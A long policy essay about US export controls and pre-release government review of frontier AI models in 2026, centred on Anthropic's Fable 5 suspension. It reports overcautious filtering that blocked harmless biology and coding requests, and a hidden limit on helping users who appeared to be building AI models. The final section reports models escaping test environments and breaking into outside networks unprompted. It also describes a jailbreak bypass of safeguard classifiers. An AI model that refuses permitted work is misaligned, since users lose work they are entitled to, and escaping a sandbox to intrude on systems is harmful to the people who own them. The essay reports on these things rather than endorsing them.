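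Fable 5 could still help programmers write fixes. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* argues that independent and open-source developers, many of them not American, increasingly need AI to keep up with attackers. AI Village, which runs public contests to break AI systems and helped draft the open letter, also points out that determined attackers can get past every current model's safeguards. If every bypass justified a recall, no company could sell a frontier model. Officials would need to say how much a bypass must expose before they act, and Lutnick's letter set no such threshold.

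### EFF's free-speech objection

EFF objected that the restriction repeated the constitutional problems of the 1990s encryption controls, including the lack of clear and fair standards. It also complained of unequal treatment, because other companies with similar models were invited to a voluntary test while Anthropic faced criminal penalties.

The export controls came from a cabinet secretary's private letter to one company. EFF mistakenly says that the administration imposed them in "a recent executive order", but Executive Order 14409 did not do so. Executive orders are normally published, whereas the public saw this letter only because Bloomberg obtained a copy. That difference strengthens EFF's complaint about standards.

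The comparison with encryption is weaker. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish his code, whereas Anthropic wanted to sell the use of a model while keeping its weights secret. A court that followed the encryption cases closely might say that Lutnick stopped a service but left the company free to publish any ideas. EFF's argument is stronger when it rests on the interests of users, who lost a tool for finding and producing information. They lost it for every subject, from chemistry homework to political speeches, although the government's stated concern was hacking.

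EFF also plays down the models' abilities, calling it "hardly a new feat" for a language model to find and exploit software flaws. The UK institute's spring tests do not quite support this, since Mythos Preview completed attacks that no earlier model had. But EFF was right that others were catching up, and the comparison with GPT-5.5 made it hard to see why only Anthropic needed a license.

### The case for acting first

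The best short defense of the government is in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless. Loveless argues that if officials believed a bypass could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical dispute afterwards. Export law has always covered software and other intangible things. Officials had little time, and they could reverse a mistaken suspension but not an attack on a hospital.

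Anthropic was also poorly placed to deny that such a power should exist. It had kept Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability. Two days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing and for a government power to block models that posed unacceptable risks. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a security researcher, as saying that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Anthropic objected instead to the process, and wanted a law with clear and fair procedures and decisions "grounded in technical facts".

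An order issued under uncertainty is easier to defend if it lasts a few days than if it lasts 18. Within hours of the shutdown, nobody outside Anthropic could use the bypass, and Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on June 15. From then on, the government could have given its reasons or let low-risk users back in while the work continued. Lutnick didn't restore access for low-risk users until June 26, and then only to Mythos 5.

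The suspension also harmed security. The UK institute had to stop testing, and allied governments lost a tool that some were using to find flaws in important systems. Just Security points out that a week earlier Trump had signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system American personnel depend on. The Commerce Department then made Anthropic cut off America's allies in much the same way. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a nation relying on foreign technology could be "unplugged overnight".

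### Retaliation or a failed safeguard

Many people suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic again. The two were still in court over the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon was right to throw Anthropic out. According to Rozenshtein, officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking ability. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the motive was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

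The later rulings on the Pentagon's measures do not settle whether the June order was retaliation. Judge Rita Lin found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", as quoted in Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Her finding makes retaliation in June more believable, but other officials had taken the Pentagon's measures months before, so it is not evidence of what Lutnick was thinking. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* also reports that the appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon.

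The dates suggest that the bypass triggered the order. That spring, the White House had been looking for ways to let agencies use Anthropic's new models. US officials helped test Fable 5's safeguards and did not stop the launch. Lutnick acted three days after the launch and, by CEPA's account, within 24 hours of Amazon's complaint. Amazon was an investor in Anthropic, so it is unlikely to have joined a campaign to ruin the company. The restriction also ended fairly quickly. On June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure.

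But the bypass does not explain everything Lutnick did. Mythos 5 lacked Fable 5's strict hacking safeguards, so a way around them was no reason to restrict Mythos 5. He also allowed Mythos 5 back first. Officials may have wanted to control who had it, but that concern also existed on June 9. The bypass also does not explain why the letter gave no reasons, or why OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received a threat of prosecution.

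Sacks says the difference arose because Anthropic had refused to cooperate, and he denied that the earlier dispute with the Pentagon played any part. Reece (2026), a software developer who commented on Sacks's post, thought the mistrust between the two sides must have influenced the decision anyway. Reece's view seems the most likely on the evidence so far. Amazon's report explains why the government acted when it did, and bad relations probably made a harsh response easier to choose.

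The four House members asked when officials first raised the problem with Anthropic, whether they requested a voluntary pause, and how long they waited before sending the letter. The answers could test Sacks's account. An email with a clear technical explanation and a reasonable deadline would support him. If the first contact came 90 minutes before the deadline and contained no details, the alleged refusal would mean much less.

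Kessler's testimony also leaves it unclear when the government evaluated the risks. He declined to confirm the report about Jassy and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation. Asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. If CAISI evaluated the bypass after Amazon complained, it seems to have had about a day. If Kessler meant the tests from before the launch, those had not led the government to stop the launch.

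At the same hearing, Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next company come forward for a voluntary review. Kessler, who heads the export office, answered that any company tempted to skip the June order's process now knows that his bureau could restrict a model with other "tools at our disposal." Whatever the motive for the Anthropic letter, he had told Congress that he could use the same powers against a company that declined the voluntary process.

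## Release on negotiated terms, July 2026

Anthropic's Fable 5 returned to the market on July 1, 2026, with a stricter hacking filter that government testers had examined. Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public after a preview limited to customers whose names it had given to officials. The government influenced the timing of both releases, but the only change it is known to have caused in a model's answers concerned computer code.

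### How Fable 5 reroutes a request

At the June 9 launch, Fable 5's safeguard classifiers covered hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Anthropic set them up to work like this:

1. A classifier checks the user's request, and what Fable 5 writes in reply, for a covered subject or an attempted jailbreak.
2. If it finds nothing, the user gets Fable 5's answer.
3. If it flags something, the system sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and tells the user.

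Someone who asks Fable 5 about a virus still gets an answer, but a weaker model writes it. Programs that used the API got an outright refusal unless the programmer had turned on the fallback, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*.

Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers flag some requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin. A wider margin catches more disguised attacks, and a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the filter reaches harmless material. But a wider margin also blocks more ordinary work, and Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider one than it gave any earlier model.

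The company said the filters came on in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, recorded a fallback on about 8 percent of its test tasks. Both averages understate how often a biologist would encounter the filters, which came on for most biology and chemistry requests to Fable 5. The Verge and NBC News found that even "what are mitochondria" could trigger them.

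Anthropic had also made Fable 5 less helpful, without telling users, when they seemed to be developing a frontier language model. The software developer Simon Willison describes an outcry over this policy, which appeared in the model's system card, the technical document released with it. Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". On June 11, its developer account, ClaudeDevs, promised in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* that these requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8. It also said the company was tuning the biology and hacking filters to trigger less often on harmless requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived the next day.

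### What changed on July 1

During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier to block the bypass that Amazon's researchers found. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so a programmer fixing a bug is more likely to get Opus 4.8 instead.

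The security gain was probably small, because attackers could have got similar help from other models throughout the suspension. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws Fable 5 had found, as described in Amazon's report. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the report's one exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it matches what the security experts who signed the June open letter had said.

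CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If they meant the old safeguards too, the government's testers had endorsed the protections whose supposed weakness led to the shutdown. Anthropic did not say which tests CAISI ran or what result would have kept the model offline.

Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5" and so to "ensure alignment across the U.S. Government", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In the full sentence, "alignment" reads more naturally as agreement among agencies, but Fortune (2026) paraphrased it as making sure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, which might suggest that officials had checked the model's opinions. The word "approve"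 was accurate, since Lutnick's department had required a license until the day before.

Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to any later model that materially advances abilities that matter to national security, along with the model's safeguards. It promised to assign staff to work with the testers, provide computing power for the tests, and report serious jailbreaks quickly. Lutnick had written on June 26 that Anthropic would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios. Some of these commitments continued nearly two years of cooperation with CAISI. But Anthropic made the new promises after 18 days without its best product, so they are poor evidence of what it would have offered voluntarily.

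Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale scores how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score low on at least the first two criteria. A scale like this could have supplied the threshold missing from Lutnick's June 12 letter, but the Commerce Department is not required to follow it.

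### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 until the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked it to start with a small group. Axios reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On June 24, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who reportedly wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had "tested and approved" it.

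The preview began on June 26 with about 20 partners. They could use the model through the API and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, but not in ChatGPT. Only organizations with their own OpenAI account representative could take part, which excluded most small companies and independent researchers before officials saw any names.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list:

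- In OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government.
- OpenAI described the process as offering names and getting feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*.
- Altman told his staff in a memo that the government was "approving access customer by customer", as The Information reported.

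The memo is probably the best guide to how the process felt inside OpenAI, which had more reason to be diplomatic in public. But Altman also had a reason to blame the government for a delay his staff disliked. It is unclear from the accounts whether officials rejected any customers, which would be the clearest sign that they were approving customers rather than commenting on them.

OpenAI objected that such a process "keeps the best tools" from users, businesses, defenders and partners abroad. But it accepted the limits as the best way to reach a wider release within weeks.

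Officials had a plausible security reason. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and OpenAI's results partly support that comparison. On one test of exploiting software flaws, the most capable version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview. In tests on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is built, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model fell short of the company's "critical" level for hacking. The government had no finished standard of its own, since the June order gave agencies until August to build their classified test.

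CAISI then tested the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given the model a "green light". According to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, OpenAI announced that night that the public launch would be on July 9 and opened the preview to users worldwide in the meantime. The preview had lasted 13 days.

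A White House official disputed the idea of a clearance. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". That is legally correct, because no statute or order required OpenAI to wait, but it does not describe what happened very well. OpenAI gave up a planned launch because officials asked, and set a new date within hours of hearing that they were satisfied.

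Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that the export controls on Anthropic were "an implicit threat" to every later developer. Fable 5 was still offline when OpenAI agreed to the preview, which fits his argument. But Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on this release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain all of OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI had also supported the June order.

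The 13 days gave CAISI time to test the model and OpenAI time to keep looking for weaknesses in its safeguards. They were too short for many hospitals or utilities to get and install new patches.

### What SpeechMap measured

SpeechMap, a volunteer project, asks AI models to help write contentious material, such as criticism of governments, satire and controversial moral arguments. Another AI model then grades whether each response does what the user asked, evades the request or refuses. *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, a SpeechMap essay that its author drafted with Fable 5's help, reported that the project had run its prompts on the returned model. It called the early picture "undramatic", with results changing for only a small fraction of prompts.

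The essay gives no refusal rates for Fable 5 before or after the suspension, so readers cannot tell how small the fraction was or in which direction the answers moved. SpeechMap had earlier graded about 569,000 responses from 269 models, or roughly 2,100 per model, so a change of one percentage point means about 21 responses. When SpeechMap replaced the model that does the grading, about 5 percent of all grades changed. The share of requests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 fully answered fell from 34.9 to 29.0 percent, although its responses were the same. SpeechMap can avoid that problem by using the same grader for both versions of Fable 5, but a model can also answer the same prompt differently on another day, so a small difference may not reflect a change in the model.

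If Anthropic had changed Fable 5's treatment of political writing as much as xAI changed grok-4-fast's, SpeechMap's prompts should have caught it. When xAI released grok-4-fast, SpeechMap found that it refused far more than the company's earlier models. xAI changed the system prompt and asked for a new test, and the score of the version that reasons before answering rose from 77.5 to 94.1 percent.

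SpeechMap's prompts are less useful for measuring the change Anthropic announced, because they ask for contentious writing, while the new classifier screens for hacking tasks. The result is therefore better evidence of whether the change also restricted political speech than of how much programming help users lost.

The older scores also show that Anthropic's models were cautious long before the suspension. Together they scored 39.3 out of 100 on SpeechMap's index, placing the company 20th. The best models from xAI and Mistral scored about 98 percent on the underlying test. Someone who saw only Fable 5's refusals could easily blame the government for caution that Anthropic's models already showed.

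### Three histories of the biology filter

SpeechMap's main argument is that counting refusals cannot show who chose them. It uses the biology filter as an example, because Anthropic announced no change to that filter on July 1 and CAISI had tested the model's safeguards. Three histories would look the same to a user:

1. Officials made no demands about biology.
2. Officials would have made demands, but the existing filter already satisfied them.
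3. Officials did make demands, and Anthropic changed nothing because the filter already met them.

Anthropic could loosen the filter whenever it liked if officials had made no demands and had none in mind, but it might need their permission if they had made demands. Users would notice no difference between the two cases on the day the model returned. SpeechMap argues that this change in who controls the filter matters more than any change in the refusal rate. It also argues that tracing a model's refusals to officials is harder than tracing deleted posts to them, which was already difficult in *Murthy v. Missouri*.

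SpeechMap is right that more outside testing could not distinguish between these histories, but it goes too far in arguing that no freedom-of-information request could. Officials would have had to communicate any demand to the company, so it might appear in an email or meeting notes, or people who heard it on a call could testify. Congress or a court could find out whether officials made a demand about biology, but would have much more trouble finding out what officials would have demanded if the filter had been weaker.

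SpeechMap also states as fact that the government reviewed and approved the thresholds at which the hacking filters trigger. The public statements don't establish this. Anthropic said CAISI had tested the safeguards, and Lutnick said his department had approved the model. Officials may have discussed particular thresholds, or they may only have checked that the bypass no longer worked.

The simplest explanation for the biology filter is Anthropic's own caution. The company had the filter in place on June 9 and said then that it preferred to release quickly with an overly broad filter than to release later with a precise one. Its hidden limit on AI development shows that it could also restrict a subject for its own reasons without telling users.

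But the government was also involved before the order. Anthropic said on June 30 that it had worked closely with officials for ten weeks, which puts the start in April, and US officials had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. They could have asked for a broad biology filter during that period. No public evidence shows that they did, but the fact that the filter predates the order does not rule it out.

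### How the filters changed afterwards

Anthropic's later adjustments are a better test of SpeechMap's claim that the company could no longer loosen its filters, at least the hacking ones.

| Date | Biology filter | Hacking filter |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Reroutes most biology and chemistry requests | Reroutes attacks, searches for flaws and some harmless work |
| June 11 | Anthropic says it is reducing false alarms | Anthropic says it is reducing false alarms |
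| July 1 | No announced change | New classifier, with more false alarms in coding |
| August 7 | About 85% fewer fallbacks | |
| September, Fable 5.1 | Still reroutes life-sciences research | Allows searches for flaws; about 60% fewer interventions in Claude Code |

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the August change let Fable 5 answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Anthropic had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should flag, then retrained it. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. The change makes it unlikely that officials had insisted on keeping the broad June filter. They could still have insisted on the narrower limits that remained, though Anthropic had its own reasons to keep those.

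The September change to the hacking filter is more surprising. Amazon's bypass had worked by getting Fable 5 to identify software flaws, and less than three months later Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the new model was allowed to do this. It still could not help write exploits or carry out penetration tests, which are authorized practice attacks on a customer's systems. The 60 percent reduction is relative to Fable 5's previous filter, so it may partly reverse the extra false alarms that began in July. But Fable 5 was not supposed to search for flaws even when it first launched.

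SpeechMap wrote in July that Anthropic "cannot meaningfully remove or loosen" the hacking filters, but Anthropic loosened them in September. The company did not say whether it had asked officials first, so it is unclear who now decides on such changes. If Anthropic acted alone, it had regained most of the control SpeechMap thought it had lost. If it needed approval, the government was supervising the filters but was willing to relax them.

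### The evidence for gatekeeping

The summer's releases provide strong evidence of gatekeeping. The government used a license requirement to keep Fable 5 off the market, named the organizations that could use Mythos 5, and persuaded OpenAI to replace the public launch of GPT-5.6 with a preview for about 20 customers. Only the preview was formally voluntary. Critics such as Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab had already called the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime". Roytburg and Nolan report that critics also objected to the lack of published criteria or an appeal. Without these, a customer left off OpenAI's list would not have known what it had to prove or to whom.

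The restrictions on general release were brief, and 13 days is less than half the 30 allowed under the June order. The government stayed involved longer in access to the strongest versions. In September, only US organizations could use Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic was coordinating with the government on extending access to others in the US and abroad. It had also enrolled the first users of a biology program "in partnership with the US government". Some of this was Anthropic's own plan, since it had said at the June launch that it would consult the government as it expanded access to Mythos 5.

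Lutnick's explanation of the improved relationship fits less well with a system of neutral tests. He said of Anthropic in an interview on September 1, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that personality clashes had worsened the spring dispute and that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, helped repair it through several conversations with Lutnick and the national cyber director. At a ministerial meeting that week, Brown praised a post by President Trump in favor of data centers. A smaller developer without a co-founder to send to Washington would have reason to worry about a process that depends so much on trust between individuals, though this does not prove that Anthropic had to flatter anyone to sell a model.

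### The evidence for content control

The evidence that the government used these reviews to control political content is very weak. Anthropic described the change it made with officials as a filter for hacking tasks, and SpeechMap looked for changes in contentious speech and found little difference. Conner says it is "easy to imagine" secret demands about content, but he presents them as a danger of the system and does not claim to have found any. OpenAI warned that GPT-5.6's safeguards might block legitimate work during the preview, but it was describing filters for hacking and biology.

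A July study shows what stronger evidence might look like. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about users' posts, asked several companies' models for flyers and poems criticizing governments. Its report, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, found that the models refused 14 percent of such requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34 percent about countries with restrictive ones. If a model began refusing to criticize American officials soon after a government review, while still criticizing foreign leaders freely, that would deserve investigation. It would not prove that anyone had demanded the change, since companies can copy a government's sensitivities by accident or out of caution.

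The Fable 5 case weakens one distinction between fixing a security problem and controlling content, because Anthropic was no longer free to refuse. In 2024, it could ignore CAISI's advice. In June 2026, it needed the Commerce Department's agreement to bring Fable 5 back worldwide, and it changed what the model would do for everyone, including programmers with no interest in hacking. The case still differs from China's political tests because its subject was security.

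## A secret framework and a tester close to the White House, August to December 2026

On August 3, 2026, a White House official said the government had finished its framework for early access to frontier models by the June order's deadline. Officials have not published the framework, and in October they refused to release any of it to a group that had sued for it. Meanwhile, CAISI lost its director and largely stopped publishing test results, and the White House asked American companies to keep new models from the UK institute until US agencies had tested them. AI agents also broke into outside computer systems that year, sometimes while their makers were still testing them, a danger that a review timed to a model's release can easily miss.

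### Seven unpublished pages

The government has classified its test of hacking ability and the threshold at which a model counts as covered. But the June order does not classify the framework, which is supposed to set the terms of access, such as confidentiality, protection against insiders and limits on how officials may use a model. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that an official said being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

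Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes abuses of executive power, requested the records on August 7 and sued on September 1. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) criticizes the government for not disclosing which companies are involved or the legal basis for the framework. The group also asked a judge to stop agencies from withholding unclassified records, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*.

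The government answered on October 30 that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). It did provide an index, which shows the framework is a seven-page document dated July 31. The index also lists a draft of the executive order from May 24, three days after Trump called off the first signing.

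The government claimed three exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act for the seven pages. Exemption 1 covers classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another law keeps secret, and Exemption 5 mostly covers internal deliberations and legal advice. The Exemption 1 claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials also went over the framework with company staff on August 4. If it contains classified passages, those employees either had security clearances or saw a version without them, which the government could presumably release.

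Courts have generally not let agencies use Exemption 5 to withhold a finished policy that they are applying to outsiders. The government could reply that the framework is voluntary and binds nobody, but that is true only if companies are free to refuse in practice.

Secrecy makes sense for the questions on a hacking test, but it is harder to see how an enemy would benefit from knowing how long officials may keep a model or how a company can dispute a decision. The Cato Institute (2026) complains that the public will not learn the reasoning behind any result. Without that reasoning, outsiders cannot tell whether a decision was made carefully or for political reasons.

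### Who has seen it

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that they and Meta had not seen details of the finished version when they arrived for the August 4 briefing. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the attendees, along with "a variety of smaller companies". But a month later, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that officials had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from their conversations. Both accounts can be true if only a few small companies attended.

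The policy would not apply to open-weight models, according to three people familiar with it who are cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The June order contains no such exception.

The exemption frees open-weight developers from government gatekeeping, and it adds little risk while their models trail the best closed ones. Officials could not have expected many Chinese developers to volunteer anyway. But the exemption covers models that nobody can recall once the weights are published. Under the framework, an American company that trained an open-weight model with the hacking ability of Mythos Preview would not be asked to volunteer it for testing before publishing the weights. Officials may have seen this problem, since they reportedly told companies that the exemption was temporary.

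On September 9, a coalition of 28 organizations asked Trump to publish the framework. They ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, to Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group on the right. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some parts may need to stay secret but asks for the standards, requirements and process to be made public. It argues that sharing these only with the largest companies could entrench their models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes the same argument.

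A developer that knows the terms in advance can set aside a month for the review and choose early customers, while one that doesn't may have to change its launch plans late. This probably affects only a small number of companies, because few developers outside the briefings are likely to have a closed model near the threshold. Open-source developers are mainly left uncertain, because only anonymous sources have said that they are exempt.

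### What the senators asked

On August 3, five Democratic senators sent the administration nine questions and asked for answers within 30 days. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they asked how officials decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict, which agencies decide, and how a company can present evidence or appeal. They also asked how the government distinguishes an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability, a distinction Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had not explained when he restricted Fable 5.

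Their seventh question, the most important for the censorship dispute, is what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a company, "formally or informally", to change a model, and how they record such demands. A complete record would largely answer SpeechMap's objection that outsiders cannot trace a model's refusals to the government. It would also be the administration's best defense if it showed only requests about hacking.

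The senators' other main argument is that customers who fear losing an American model overnight will turn to Chinese ones. They point out that a Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the June shutdown. The shutdown may have helped, but a share price can rise for many reasons. Their second example is more concrete. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's network in July, that company used a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too much of the work. This is good evidence that filters against hacking can hurt defenders, but weaker evidence about the effects of government pressure, because companies had their own reasons to build such filters.

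*Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the framework was still secret as of October 6, and that two Democratic senators were asking how much the industry had influenced it. Their concern is nearly the opposite of the fear that officials are controlling the companies. Both concerns could be valid, since the largest companies might accept government control over releases in return for a role in writing the rules.

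### Whether this is licensing

In an article for the Center for American Progress, written after officials finished the framework, Adam Conner argues that they have built a licensing system one step at a time. The administration now sets standards for models, influences who gets them first and tells companies when it is satisfied. He writes that these steps together amount to a license, though none does alone. In his view, the system depends on the threat of more export controls like those in June.

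Conner worries most about favoritism. In his example, officials secretly let the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic one, have a new model before an election. The developer would have to agree to this, since the order has companies and officials choose partners together. Democrats could still use every model already on sale, so their disadvantage would last only until the public release and would depend on how much better the new model was. But the order doesn't limit how long partners can have a model to themselves, and Democrats might never learn why they had been left out. Protect Democracy asked for documents identifying the partners and did not get any.

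His second hypothetical requires less cooperation. A president could hold up one company's model and let a competitor, perhaps one his family had invested in, release its own. The government had already delayed models from two companies that summer. There is no public evidence that anyone delayed them for profit or to help a party, and Conner concedes that another administration might have restricted Anthropic's models too.

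*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes a similar view from Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She calls the arrangement a "soft compliance" system because a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides its model threatens national security.

The administration still says that the June order created a voluntary program. In August, an official added that the government was working with "many more" companies than the three leading developers. These answers address the program's legal form, but Conner's argument is about what happens to a company that refuses. Publishing the framework would help the administration respond to that argument, particularly if the text promises that officials will not punish a refusal. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations had a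 point when he objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world", because a company cannot judge how voluntary a program is without reading its terms.

### A testing center without a director

CAISI does the government's unclassified testing. In April, the administration reversed its choice of a former Anthropic researcher to run the center (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months (The Next Web, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). As of November, the head of NIST was also CAISI's acting director (Associated Press, carried by ABC News).

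The center has also mostly stopped reporting publicly. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the June order. There was at least one exception: CAISI and the UK institute published their assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

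When CAISI published its evaluations, outsiders could check its work. Readers of its 2025 DeepSeek report could see that CAISI scored political answers as well as security, and could object to the method. If CAISI asked an unreleased American model political questions today, outsiders would probably not find out. They would also not find out if CAISI discovered a serious danger and a company released the model anyway.

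Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear that political staff could alter the center's findings or tone them down to please the technology industry. In 2024, Republicans feared that the center would be too strict about what models say. A tester that answers to political staff could be too lenient or too strict, depending on what those staff want, and outsiders would not see either problem if the results were kept secret.

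Others think the arrangement could bring CAISI influence and perhaps more money. They may be right about influence. The discussion during the first response to Mythos was among cabinet secretaries and senior White House aides, according to a Politico account that Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* summarizes. A small center inside NIST is unlikely to be heard among them without a patron. CAISI also needs money, since its $10 million a year has to cover tests of every leading developer's models. OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase CAISI's funding, and in October Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, did the same in a letter described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

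But Transformer points out that no law sets out CAISI's current duties, so a larger budget might not give it the authority to carry them out. An informal link to the White House might not give it that authority either. The link could make the center important while somebody in the White House takes an interest, but it would not help a director who wanted to publish an unwelcome result.

### American testers first

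On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that US officials wanted to review the new models before international partners got them.

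Anthropic appears to have complied with the request, having already kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute that month. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, and it is unclear whether the company complied. Both companies declined to comment on the request.

A senior administration official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". Such a policy would have been fairly new, since CAISI and the UK institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet together in 2024, and British testers worked on Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June. The official may have meant only that American testers should start first, but if they take 30 days and the company launches on day 31, British testers get no time before release.

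The security reason for keeping a model from British testers is also weaker than it first appears. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, American and British hospitals get the patch at the same time. Excluding British testers does not speed up the fix, and could slow it if they would have found the flaw. It does mean that fewer people know about a flaw before it is patched, but that advantage is modest when the people excluded work for the government of a close ally.

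A second tester is valuable because it makes different mistakes. In the 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model ranked differently against older models on the two institutes' hacking tasks. If each institute had a 30 percent chance of missing a particular dangerous ability, and their mistakes were unrelated, the chance that both would miss it would be 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. Real testers share some methods and work on the same version of a model, so the true figure would be between 9 and 30 percent. Shutting out the British testers would raise it to 30 percent.

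The public loses information too. The UK institute supplied some of the best independent figures on Mythos Preview, and with CAISI saying little publicly, people may have only the developer's own results on launch day. The institute can still test Opus 5.5 because anyone can buy access to it, but it can test Mythos 5.1 only if Anthropic or the US government gives it access.

When officials briefed companies in August, it was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in October whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. A request that is not based on any published rule, and that at least one company seems to have followed, supports his licensing argument better than his election example does. But the request affects who may examine a model and has no obvious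 connection with what the model says.

### Agents that broke into other systems

In July, OpenAI was evaluating models internally when they escaped their testing environment and, without being told to, broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic then confirmed that its own models had broken into other companies' systems three times. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), Meta disclosed in August that its Muse Spark 1.1 had done something similar during safety testing.

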